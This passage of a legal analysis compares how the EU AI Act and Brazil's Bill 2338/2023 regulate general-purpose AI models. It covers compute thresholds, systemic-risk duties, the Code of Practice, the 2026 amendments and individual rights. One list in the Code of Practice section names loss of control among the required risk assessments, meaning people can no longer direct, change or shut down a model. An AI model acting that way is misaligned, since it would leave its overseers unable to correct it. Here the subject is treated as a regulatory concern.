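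By January 2023 ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users. The Parliament adopted its own text in June 2023, with a new Article 28b on foundation models. According to a comparison by the Council of the EU, the Parliament's text differed in targeting models before anyone had built them into a system, and in writing the requirements into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe the aim as catching problems such as language bias early in development, whatever the final application. The Parliament's text would also have required more testing of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity.

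Several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged the Parliament's approach in the autumn negotiations. The two sides settled on 8 December 2023 after a 36-hour session. The final Act drops the term "foundation model" and has one category, the general-purpose model, with light duties for most developers and heavier ones for the developers of the most capable models. It keeps the Parliament's idea of regulating the model directly. Gstrein and colleagues consider its requirements somewhat more relaxed than the Parliament's.

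### What counts as a general-purpose model

Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into various other systems or applications, regardless of how the developer releases it. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market.

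"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the EU offers two numerical guides. Recital 98, which the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) reproduces, suggests that models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained on a large amount of data, should qualify. Under the Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP of compute and can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

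Training a language model is commonly estimated to take six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. By this estimate, training on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10^23 FLOP for a model with one billion parameters and 10^25 FLOP, the Act's higher threshold, for a model with 100 billion.

The 10^23 figure is only indicative, because a model above it may lack generality and one below it may have enough. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Because of the condition about language, images and video, a model trained only on viral genomes does not meet the indicative test, however much compute its developer used. Its narrow range of tasks also makes it unlikely to qualify under the definition itself. The developer could then have no duties under the model rules even if the model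 would help someone design a pathogen.

### The baseline duties and the open-source exemption

The developer of any general-purpose model has four main duties, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
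- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using an official template.

A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a developer to make its model safer or stops it from releasing one with known defects. They mainly help others learn about the model. A recruitment software company can learn what the model was tested for, and a newspaper can find out more about whether the developer trained on its articles.

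Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights, architecture and usage information, are exempt from the two documentation duties. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content. The European Commission adds that they need no EU representative and that developers who charge for the model do not qualify for the exemption.

Gstrein and colleagues attribute the exemption to an assumption that the information is already public. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, gives a different reason: a developer who publishes the weights gives up control over later use, so responsibility should shift to whoever deploys the model. That argument works reasonably well for a small model in recruitment software but badly for one that could help with a cyberattack, because the attacker won't comply with any rules and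 the developer cannot recall the weights. The Act therefore withdraws the exemption from models with systemic risk.

### Systemic risk, element by element

The heavier duties depend on whether a model has "systemic risk". In everyday language that could mean almost any large danger, but the definition in Article 3 has several parts:

- It must be a risk, which the Act defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity.
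- The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. This can result from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm has occurred or is reasonably foreseeable.
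- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", that is, through the companies and products that depend on the model.

Recital 110 of the Act (European Union, 2024) gives examples of systemic risks from general-purpose models, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

Help with a cyberattack easily fits the Act's definition of systemic risk. The danger grows with the model's capabilities, it threatens public security, and any product built on the model may pass it on. Discrimination in hiring affects a fundamental right, and a bias in one model can reach every recruitment tool that uses it. But it fits the definition less well because much weaker models also discriminate, which makes it harder to call the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities.

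*Top 10 impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition looks circular at first, since it defines a model with systemic risk by risks specific to such models' capabilities. This causes less trouble in practice because the classification rule starts with capabilities. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it.

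The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will be reached, so the notice may be due during training. In the notice, the developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The heavier duties apply from the moment the model passes the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission agrees and informs the developer.

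The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute and the model's reach, for which Gstrein and colleagues mention a figure of 10,000 registered business users. A very popular model can therefore enter the class even if it took little compute to train.

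Gstrein and colleagues find these criteria both vague and overly precise. They suspect that legislators gave up on the technical details and simply gave officials the means to investigate the biggest models. The charge of false precision seems weaker, because a developer can rebut the presumption and the Commission can go beyond it. Vagueness is the more serious problem, since neither the Act nor its annex specifies how many of the criteria a model must meet or how to weigh reach against capability. The Commission must also update the threshold when technology makes that necessary, but the text in force since July 2026 still sets it at 10^25.

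Article 55 gives the developer of a model with systemic risk four further duties. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. The risks to assess include those from a model's development, sale and use, according to the wording reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The developer must also track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Finally, it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

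These are the first duties in the Act relevant to the company hit by a cyberattack. They require the model's developer to assess beforehand whether the model could help an attacker, and to act on the result. They do not give the company a claim for damages.

### The Code of Practice and its four compulsory risks

One task of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was to list the risks that a developer has to assess under Article 55, which does not list them itself. Independent experts drafted the code with the help of close to 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* dates its publication to 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and a third chapter, on safety and security, is for developers of models with systemic risk.

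Every signatory to the third chapter must assess four risks for each such model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where the model makes it easier to build or use such weapons;
- cyber offence, where it helps people attack computer systems;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- harmful manipulation, where it helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

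Three of these are plainly catastrophic risks. Manipulation is closer to a question of rights, but the Code addresses it only when it is used on a large scale or against powerful targets, not when a chatbot talks one customer into a bad purchase.

The choice of these four was disputed during the drafting. The first draft had two groups of risks, the second of which was called "additional". The third draft, of March 2025, made that second group optional and moved discrimination, which had been compulsory, into it. The group also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression, critical infrastructure, the environment and democratic processes.

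In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) argued that this misread the Act. Two of them were taking part in the drafting process, and Caroli had helped write the Act as a Parliament staff member. Their main legal argument was that systemic risk can come from a model's large-scale adoption as well as its advanced capabilities. The Act's lead negotiators made the same point in a public letter to the Commission.

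The critics also cited research finding that advanced models still discriminate, but more covertly than older ones. They noted that developers had trained some popular models on data containing images of child sexual abuse. Outsiders discovered such images in one well-known dataset, LAION-5B, only because it was open. When a dataset is closed, the developer may be the only one able to clean it. Their last example was DeepSeek's R1, which by the company's account used too little compute to reach the threshold. Even if the Commission designated R1 anyway and DeepSeek signed the Code, they argued, the company could leave the model's reported bias and harmful content unaddressed.

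The drafters' reasons are known mostly from their critics. The first was that risks to rights are not among the main risks that stem from high-impact capabilities. The second was economic. A participant at a workshop on the draft spoke of reducing demands on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation.

The definition's wording partly supports each side. The drafters can rely on its requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. The critics pass over this requirement too quickly when they treat wide adoption as enough, since the definition presents reach as a way for such a risk to affect the market. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, and a recital mentions discriminatory content. It is hard to see why legislators would have included them if developers could ignore the whole category. Nothing in the definition supports the economic reason.

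The final Code kept the four compulsory risks and gave the others somewhat more weight than the third draft had. Signatories must also consider whether their model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. If a developer concludes that discrimination is a systemic risk of its model, it must assess and mitigate that risk as it does the four compulsory ones. But the developer makes this judgement itself, and it has an obvious interest in identifying few risks.

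A practical argument also supports the drafters' choice. Data protection law already covers privacy, and the high-risk tier was meant to address discrimination in hiring and credit, but no other part of the Act required anyone to test whether a model could help with biological weapons. When the Code appeared, the high-risk duties for listed uses were due to apply about a year later.

### Who signed, and what signing means

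The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

The Act's duties apply even to companies that don't sign the voluntary Code. If Meta, which has not signed, has a model in the systemic-risk class, it must still assess systemic risks and show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Signatories can point to the Code instead of defending their own methods. The AI Office also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

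The law gives companies that follow the Code less than the "presumption of compliance" that Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues described. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the codes have limited legal effect and do not grant a presumption of conformity, and only a formal European standard can grant one. A signatory can therefore follow the Code and still be found to have broken the Act, although the Commission would have to explain that finding after accepting the Code as adequate.

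### The 2026 Digital Omnibus

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was the first substantial amendment to the Act. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have applied. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated it from a larger package of digital reforms to meet that deadline.

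According to the recitals, the delay was needed because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, as was the guidance meant to stand in for them, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The high-risk duties for listed uses moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the model duties kept their original dates.

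| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for breaches of the model duties; most transparency duties, such as telling users that they are talking to an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans on sexual imagery |
| 2 August 2027 | Model duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
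| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The two new bans cover systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Both were on the optional list in the Code's third draft, and legislators have now dealt with them in the Act's top tier. The bans do not depend entirely on a system's intended purpose. A developer breaks the rule if it sells a system for making such images, or if the system's design or capabilities make them a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has not put reasonable and adequate safeguards in place. An all-purpose image generator can therefore fall under a ban because of its capabilities. The European Union suggests safeguards such as cleaning the training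 data and training the model to refuse, which both change the model itself, and filtering its output.

The Act's original timetable was already unusual in applying the model duties a year before the high-risk duties for listed uses. The Omnibus widened that gap to two years and four months. Even the later deadline for older models, in August 2027, now comes before the first high-risk duties.

The newer rules could take effect first partly because they needed less preparation. They apply to a small number of developers, a single EU office supervises them, and the Code of Practice substitutes for formal standards until those exist. The high-risk tier applies to companies in many industries and depends on standards and on authorities in 27 countries. Product safety law had used such standards and authorities for decades, but the ones for AI had to be set up.

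In December 2026, the developer of a leading model must assess whether the model could help someone attack a power grid, while a company that sells software for ranking job applicants has no high-risk duties under the Act. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still protect applicants. This timing also weakens the practical argument for leaving discrimination off the Code's compulsory list, because the high-risk tier, which was supposed to deal with it, will not apply for another year.

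It affects the baseline duties too. A model developer must already give companies that build on its model the information they need to meet their own duties under the Act. For a recruitment software company, the most important of those duties do not apply yet, but the information may still help the company prepare, and it may need the time to do so.

The Act treats older models and older high-risk systems differently. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. High-risk systems already on the market when their duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A developer that first sold a ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it, and a private employer could keep using it, without either ever coming under the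 high-risk rules. The exemption may not last long for most recruitment tools built on general-purpose models, because developers replace those models every year or so, and moving a tool to a new model might count as a significant design change.

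## Whether the EU Act is in substance a rights law or a risk law

EU officials and many scholars present the AI Act as a law that protects fundamental rights, but a recital commits it to a "clearly defined risk-based approach". Some critics think a risk law cannot protect rights properly, others think the Act is a poor risk law, and a third group thinks its rights language hides an administrative system. They also disagree about what should trigger a duty for the developer of a general-purpose model.

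### Weighing rights against risks

The digital rights group Access Now objected to risk tiers before the Commission had published its proposal. Access Now's *The EU should regulate AI on the basis of rights, not risks* (2021) accepts that companies can usefully assess their own operational risks. But under the Commission's plan, companies would weigh those risks against other people's fundamental rights, and would have an incentive to play down the danger to sell their products. Access Now contrasts this with the GDPR, under which people keep their rights whatever the level of risk.

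Suppose a recruitment tool rejects one applicant in ten thousand because of their ethnic origin. The tool has discriminated against that applicant, even if a risk manager might consider the rate tolerable. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, favours risk-based regulation but largely agrees with Access Now on this point. He writes that violations can differ in scale and degree of blame, but an activity is either legal or illegal. Risk analysis also tends to look at the average citizen, so it can dismiss a very serious harm to one person.

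Access Now wanted every AI application, public or private, to undergo a human rights impact assessment, with the burden of proof on whoever wanted to develop or use it. It also wanted bans on uses that no safeguard could make acceptable, such as biometric mass surveillance. Leufer and Hidvegi, who co-wrote Access Now's paper, returned to the subject after the EU had settled the Act's text. In *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* (2024), they argue that moving away from the GDPR's approach undermines the Act's ability to protect human rights. They expect other countries to copy the weaker model.

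One reply is that the GDPR still applies alongside the Act, so nobody lost a data protection right when the Act introduced risk tiers. Protection is weaker only compared with the broader AI law that Access Now wanted. That comparison still matters for harms that data protection law does not cover.

Another reply is that European law already weighs many rights against other interests, as the GDPR does when a company relies on legitimate interest. *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* proposes a framework for the AI Act that considers fundamental rights together with companies' legitimate purposes and the cost of regulation. This could make the weighing more systematic, but a company that does the weighing for a system it sells would still have a conflict of interest, which is the more persuasive part of Access Now's case.

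Access Now also warned that dangerous systems would escape oversight if legislators put them in the wrong class. The 2021 proposal largely left out general-purpose models, although Access Now had been thinking of systems such as facial recognition and welfare fraud detection. An assessment for all applications would have covered chatbots from the start. But developers would then have had to assess how a product with no particular use might affect people's rights, and Access Now did not explain how.

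### How well the Act works as a risk law

Ebers, whose research had support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, wants a more consistent risk law that weighs benefits as well as harms, relies on evidence, treats technologies alike and lets regulators correct mistaken classifications.

He thinks the Act's closed list of high-risk uses fails this test because it classifies typical cases instead of assessing the risk of each system. A tool that only finds duplicate records can fall into a listed area, and its developer must then document why it qualifies for an exemption. A robot that talks every day with elderly people in care may stay outside the high-risk tier because it is not a medical device, even though it could affect their mental health.

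The Act also has no explicit method for weighing a system's benefits against its risks. Some opaque medical systems, for example, are much more accurate than transparent ones. EU medical device law lets a manufacturer argue that the benefits outweigh the risk, but Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act does.

His third complaint is about evidence. When the Commission proposed the Act, it admitted that there was little robust evidence of harm from AI. It relied heavily on public consultations, which included closed questions with suggested answers. In some areas, its proposal still departed from what most respondents wanted. The Parliament and the Council then added bans and high-risk uses with little or no justification.

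Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, thinks by contrast that legislators favoured innovation by limiting most duties to a closed list of uses and tolerating an "acceptable" level of risk. On this reading, they considered benefits when they designed the tiers, even if nobody considers them again for each product. A case-by-case system would be more precise, but companies would find it harder to know in advance whether they had duties.

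The lack of evidence may also reflect a deliberate choice. Vargas and De Gregorio observe that EU digital regulation increasingly rests on constitutional values, whereas traditional risk regulation relied on scientific evidence. Legislators who take this approach can act against discrimination without first having statistics on it. But "risk" in such a law is partly a judgement about values, which is close to what Ebers says.

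One of Ebers's practical complaints was that makers of AI-equipped machinery would face overlapping rules on matters such as human oversight. The European Union addressed this in its 2026 amendment by removing machinery from most of the Act and telling the Commission to put matching AI requirements into machinery law.

### The objection to regulating models

Ebers considers duties on general-purpose models inconsistent with a risk-based approach. If risk comes from use, a developer whose model has countless uses cannot foresee or reduce the risks of each one. He accepts the duty to inform companies that build on the model, but he sees no connection between the required copyright policy and the Act's concern with health, safety and rights. He also doubts that developers can usefully document bias in the abstract, because what counts as bias depends on context. His example is Google's Gemini,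 which produced ethnically diverse but historically inaccurate pictures, including some of black Vikings.

He is more troubled by the duties for models with systemic risk. He argues that regulators can specify and quantify the probability of a particular injury, but not effects on a whole market or society. Like Wang and Barocas, he distrusts compute thresholds. He attributes the 10^25 FLOP threshold to lobbying by France and Germany, which wanted to keep the start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha below it.

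Ebers's argument about foresight is stronger for hiring than for cyberattacks, because a developer can test a model's hacking skills before it has any customers. He also complained that developers had no guidance on which risks were systemic, but he was writing before the Code of Practice named four that signatories must assess. Lobbying may explain why legislators chose the threshold, but that does not show whether it is too high or too low.

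### What the rights language does

In *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025), Mei and Sag question whether the Act is a rights law. They are responding to a view they associate mainly with the legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose book *Digital Empires* (2023) describes EU technology law as centred on people and their rights. Mei and Sag argue that EU legislators use rights as tools for managing risk and keeping institutions stable. They trace this approach to Europe's long effort to prevent conflict between states, integrate their economies and hold a union of many countries together.

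To support the historical argument, they compare EU and US rules in five domains: data privacy, cybersecurity, healthcare, labour and misinformation. In cybersecurity, they contrast preventive risk management in the EU with an agency-driven approach in the US. They find that the EU puts stability first, while the US favours innovation, flexible markets and decentralised government. They conclude that the real division is about stability and markets, and that it is misleading to describe one side as protecting rights and the other as neglecting them. A pattern across five domains is better evidence for this than the wording of one statute would be.

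The Maltese lawyer Ian Gauci points out in *The European Union's AI Settlement* that the developer of a high-risk system must identify risks, reduce them and then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as in product safety law. Officials can inspect the files and arrange tests, but the Act creates no separate tribunal that can stop a system on rights grounds alone. Ebers likewise finds only two individual rights in the Act, both "rudimentary": a right to an explanation and a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products.

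The 2026 amendment made the system a little more administrative. An equality body investigating a recruitment tool must now ask the market surveillance authority for the documents that the Act requires. It can still ask the company directly if another law gives it that power.

Yet the administrative route can protect rights too. Market surveillance authorities can demand changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. Legislators' reasons for passing a law also do not determine what a person can claim under it. Mei and Sag extend their thesis to the GDPR, but it fits that law less well than the AI Act because people can use the GDPR to demand access to their data or its correction.

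In the revised version of their paper, *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation*, Mei and Sag reject the presumption that other nations should copy the EU uncritically. They do not claim that the American approach is better. Their warning is useful to legislators elsewhere, but legislators cannot use it to decide which models a law should cover.

### Two rights provisions inside the tiers

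Other scholars think the Act combines the two designs. *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance* (Pavlidis, 2026) places fundamental rights at the center of a risk-based framework. Mantelero considers the Act primarily a product safety law, but he credits the Parliament with adding the fundamental rights impact assessment to a Commission proposal that had stressed rights without protecting them adequately. That assessment (Article 27) and the right to an explanation (Article 86) are the main evidence for a mixed reading.

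| | Article 27: impact assessment | Article 86: explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Public bodies and private providers of public services, for most listed uses; any deployer that uses AI to assess creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance | Any deployer that bases a decision about a person on a listed high-risk system, except in critical infrastructure |
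| When it arises | Before the deployer first uses the system | After a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, if the person asks |
| What the deployer must provide | An account of the planned use, the people it may affect, the risks to them, human oversight and the response if harm occurs | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
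| Who receives it | The market surveillance authority | The affected person |

Article 27 leaves out most private employers. A supermarket, for example, can use a tool for ranking job applicants without the assessment that a town council must complete first. Gauci also considers the procedure weaker than the GDPR's impact assessment. A company that still finds a high risk after taking precautions must, under the GDPR, consult the data protection authority before it proceeds. Article 27 requires the deployer to report its results but not to wait for an answer. The 2026 amendment lets deployers reuse parts of their GDPR assessments and requires the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire, which will save work but may encourage perfunctory assessments.

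Article 86 does cover the supermarket. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* requires the deployer to have taken the decision "on the basis of the output" of the system. The applicant can therefore still have a claim if a manager makes the final choice, whereas the GDPR's right concerning automated decisions applies only if the decision is solely automated. The applicant must also believe that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

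The consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. But Article 86 does not itself entitle anyone to a new decision. It also does not apply where EU law provides otherwise, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded*. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc therefore questions how much the article adds if the GDPR already contains a right to an explanation, but still expects the new right to be useful.

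The two articles start to apply on different dates. Article 27 is among the postponed high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right to an explanation among the Act's remedies, which the EU did not postpone, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies listed systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so the right is probably of no use before then. Even afterwards, the exemption for older systems seems to cover deployers too, so a private employer that keeps using an unchanged older tool may never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86.

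Neither article applies to a general-purpose model as such, because both impose duties on the deployer of a listed system. A company that only supplies a model is not a deployer and makes no decision about the applicant. A supplier that uses its model to rank its own job applicants owes them an explanation as an employer. Article 86 gives no claim to a patient who gets a bad answer from a general-purpose chatbot, or to a company that suffers a cyberattack planned with one.

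Even when an employer's recruitment tool contains a general-purpose model, the applicant's claim is against the employer. The employer may have to ask the software company for information, and the software company depends on the model's developer for it. Perhaps none of them can say exactly why the model preferred one CV to another. The employer can still explain that the tool scored applicants, that everyone below a certain score was rejected, and whether a manager reviewed the result.

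In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit call the Act a medley of product safety and fundamental rights law that may deliver too little of either. The limits of Articles 27 and 86 support their concern about rights. Still, an applicant who can learn how an employer used a ranking tool is better placed to bring a discrimination claim.

### What the labels predict about coverage

The risk label is a better guide than the rights label to what the Act covers, even if Ebers is right that the tiers measure risk badly. Duties in the high-risk tier and under both rights provisions depend on listed uses, as a lawyer would expect of a risk law. A lawyer who thought of the Act only as a rights law would expect it to protect people wherever AI affected their rights, and would wrongly conclude that the supermarket must carry out an impact assessment and that the patient has a right to an explanation.

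The Act gives a developer duties because it used a certain amount of compute, which a lawyer would not expect of either a rights law or a risk law. Ebers says that the rules on systemic risk have nothing in common with proper risk regulation, but others could reasonably call them risk-based because they concern possible harm. This dispute is mostly about words, since the developer must carry out the same tests either way. Much of the argument over whether the EU is rights-driven is also about words.

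Other disagreements would change what companies have to do. Access Now's proposal would require an assessment from both the supermarket and the maker of a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Ebers would reserve heavy duties for systems whose particular use justifies them. Applied strictly, his principle would mainly require a model developer to supply information to companies that build on its model. The developer would not have to test whether the model could help someone attack a power grid before selling it. Access Now's assessment would at least require the developer to consider the model's effects on human rights, but it would cover help for an attacker only if the assessor interpreted those rights broadly enough.

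## Brazil's Bill 2338/2023: a rights chapter joined to risk tiers

Brazil's main AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, began with a chapter of rights for everyone affected by an AI system, whereas the EU added a few individual rights to a law built mainly from risk tiers. Before passing the bill on 10 December 2024, the Senate moved the strongest of the bill's rights into the high-risk tier and added duties for general-purpose systems. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on the bill by October 2026.

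### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, set up a commission of jurists in 2022 to prepare a law on AI, and on 3 May 2023 he introduced a bill based on its work. *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) aims to protect fundamental rights and ensure that AI systems are safe and reliable. The Senate later added responsible innovation and competitiveness as objectives.

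A temporary committee handled the bill. Its rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes, revised the text several times between June and December 2024, while his colleagues proposed 198 amendments. Brasil de Fato (2024) reports that the committee approved the revised text without a roll call after the party groups reached a deal. The full Senate passed it five days later. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* lists only four senators who voted against it.

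AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023) reproduces the original bill in English. It differs from the Senate's text on most of the points that matter for general-purpose models:

| | Bill of May 2023 | Senate text of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rights in every tier | Prior information, explanation, contestation, human participation, non-discrimination, privacy | Information about interacting with AI, non-discrimination, privacy |
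| Rights in the high-risk tier only | None | Explanation, contestation, human review |
| Deadline for an explanation | 15 days, extendable once | A "reasonable" period, with details left to the regulator |
| Preliminary risk assessment | Compulsory for every system | Optional, except for general-purpose and generative systems |
| High-risk list | 14 entries | 12 entries, several with added conditions |
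| General-purpose systems | One sentence | A separate section |

### The tier decides which rights exist

Article 5 of the text that the Senate sent to the Chamber of Deputies gives three rights to any person or group affected by an AI system, whatever its level of risk. The first is to be informed that they are dealing with an AI system, including through standard icons or symbols. The second is to privacy and data protection, which mostly restates existing law. The third is to be free from unlawful or abusive discrimination and to have discriminatory bias corrected.

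Article 6 adds three rights for people affected by a high-risk system. They can demand an explanation of its decision, recommendation or prediction, they can contest that output and ask for a review, and they can have a human review decisions. This last right depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

These rights work well for a job applicant whom a recruitment tool ranks near the bottom. Recruitment is on the high-risk list, and Article 6 covers recommendations, so the applicant can ask for an explanation even if a manager made the final choice. The explanation must be free and in simple language. The applicant can then seek a review, which the EU's right to an explanation does not include. The bill also tells the regulator to issue guidelines on exercising these rights against each company involved, not only the employer.

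A patient who types symptoms into a general-purpose chatbot gets much less protection. The high-risk list includes health applications that assist with diagnoses and medical procedures, if they pose a significant risk to physical and mental integrity. A diagnostic product sold to clinics qualifies, but a general-purpose assistant may not. If the assistant stays outside the tier, the patient still has the right to know that it is an AI system, to have their data handled lawfully and to be treated equally. But if the assistant's answer is that their symptoms are harmless, they have no right to an explanation or to have someone at the company review it. If the answer injures them, they can still sue under consumer or civil law, which the bill leaves in place.

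Under the 2023 bill, the patient could have asked for an explanation of any AI recommendation. They could also have contested it and requested human review if it significantly affected their interests. The company would have had to state the system's logic, the data it used and their sources, its criteria and, where appropriate, the weight of each.

Anna Keller, the dentist whom a chatbot falsely accuses of fraud, might also have benefited from the 2023 bill, which let people correct inaccurate data that AI systems used and contest inferences drawn by imprecise or statistically unreliable methods. A false sentence that a model produced because it sounded plausible comes close to being such an inference. Under the Senate text, Keller would have only data protection law to rely on, and a correction under that law may be only a filter on the chatbot's answers.

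The patient and Keller may not have lost much. A developer usually cannot list the criteria behind a language model's answer or say how much each one counted, so many explanations would have been vague. Human review would have been more useful, because somebody with medical knowledge could have corrected the answer. But a chatbot company with millions of users might have received a huge number of requests. Limiting the duty to high-risk systems makes it manageable, but excludes people whom an unlisted system harms just as badly.

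The Senate had considered a middle course. Senado Federal describes 2024 amendments on the rights of people affected by AI that is high-risk or "produces relevant legal effects". Under that wording, a person could have claimed the stronger rights because of a system's effect on them, even if its use was not listed as high-risk. By December, only the high-risk condition remained.

In *Complementação de Voto*, Gomes links changes in Article 6 and the law's scope to amendments by Senators Marcos Pontes, Marcos Rogério and Laércio Oliveira, which he accepted in part. He rejected Senator Mecias de Jesus's proposal to subject the rights in Article 6 to further tests, including technical feasibility, reasonableness and usefulness.

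Dropping the alternative condition can affect someone who is refused a loan. The 2023 bill listed credit scoring as high-risk, but the Senate's list has no separate entry for it. Credit scoring could still qualify as an assessment of access to an "essential" private service if regulators consider credit essential. Otherwise the applicant has no right to an explanation under the bill, however serious the refusal is for them. Brazil's data protection law lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including credit decisions, but this does not cover decisions in which a bank employee had a real part.

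### Banned uses

Article 13 bans the development, deployment and use of AI systems for purposes that include inducing people to behave in ways that harm themselves or others, exploiting their vulnerabilities to do so, predicting from someone's traits or past behaviour whether they will commit a crime, and producing or spreading child sexual abuse material. It also bans social scoring by public authorities if it is illegitimate or disproportionate, autonomous weapons, and real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces. The ban on biometric identification has exceptions for certain criminal investigations, searches for missing people, arrests of people caught in the act, and the recapture of fugitives. Mecias de Jesus proposed an amendment, summarised by the Senado Federal, to delete this ban, but the ban stayed in the bill.

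Some of these bans are weaker than they look. The bill exempts systems developed and used exclusively for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons would not stop the armed forces from having them. The ban on crime prediction overlaps with the high-risk list, which includes systems that administrative authorities use to predict offences by profiling people. A court would have to decide which rule applies.

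For general-purpose models, the last sentence of Article 13 may matter more than the list of banned purposes. It requires every developer, with no tier or threshold, to take measures to prevent people from using their systems for those purposes. A company that sells an all-purpose image generator for making illustrations would therefore have to guard against its use for child abuse material. The EU introduced a comparable safeguard duty in 2026. The Brazilian duty would cover all the banned purposes, but these do not include breaking into computer networks or building biological weapons.

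### The high-risk list and its conditions

The high-risk list in Article 14 resembles the EU AI Act's. It covers recruitment and worker management, education, essential services, emergency calls, the courts, health, self-driving vehicles, emotion recognition, border control, some police and administrative investigations, and the safety of critical infrastructure. Like the EU Act, it leaves out systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or do not influence the result.

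The Senate added conditions to several entries in the high-risk list. A self-driving vehicle is high-risk only if its use can create a significant risk of injury, and an admissions system only if it is a "determining factor" in choosing students. These conditions now limit people's rights as well as companies' duties. For example, an applicant rejected by a university after an AI system scored their essay can demand an explanation only if the score was a determining factor, but they would need the explanation to find out whether it was.

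Under Article 15, regulators can add a use to the list if it meets at least one of several criteria, such as serious bias, irreversible damage or effects on vulnerable groups. Gomes defends this partly on grounds of fair competition, arguing that a company should not gain an advantage because legislators failed to foresee its risky product. Sector authorities draw up the detailed lists after public participation and a regulatory impact study, and the affected industries must have a chance to comment.

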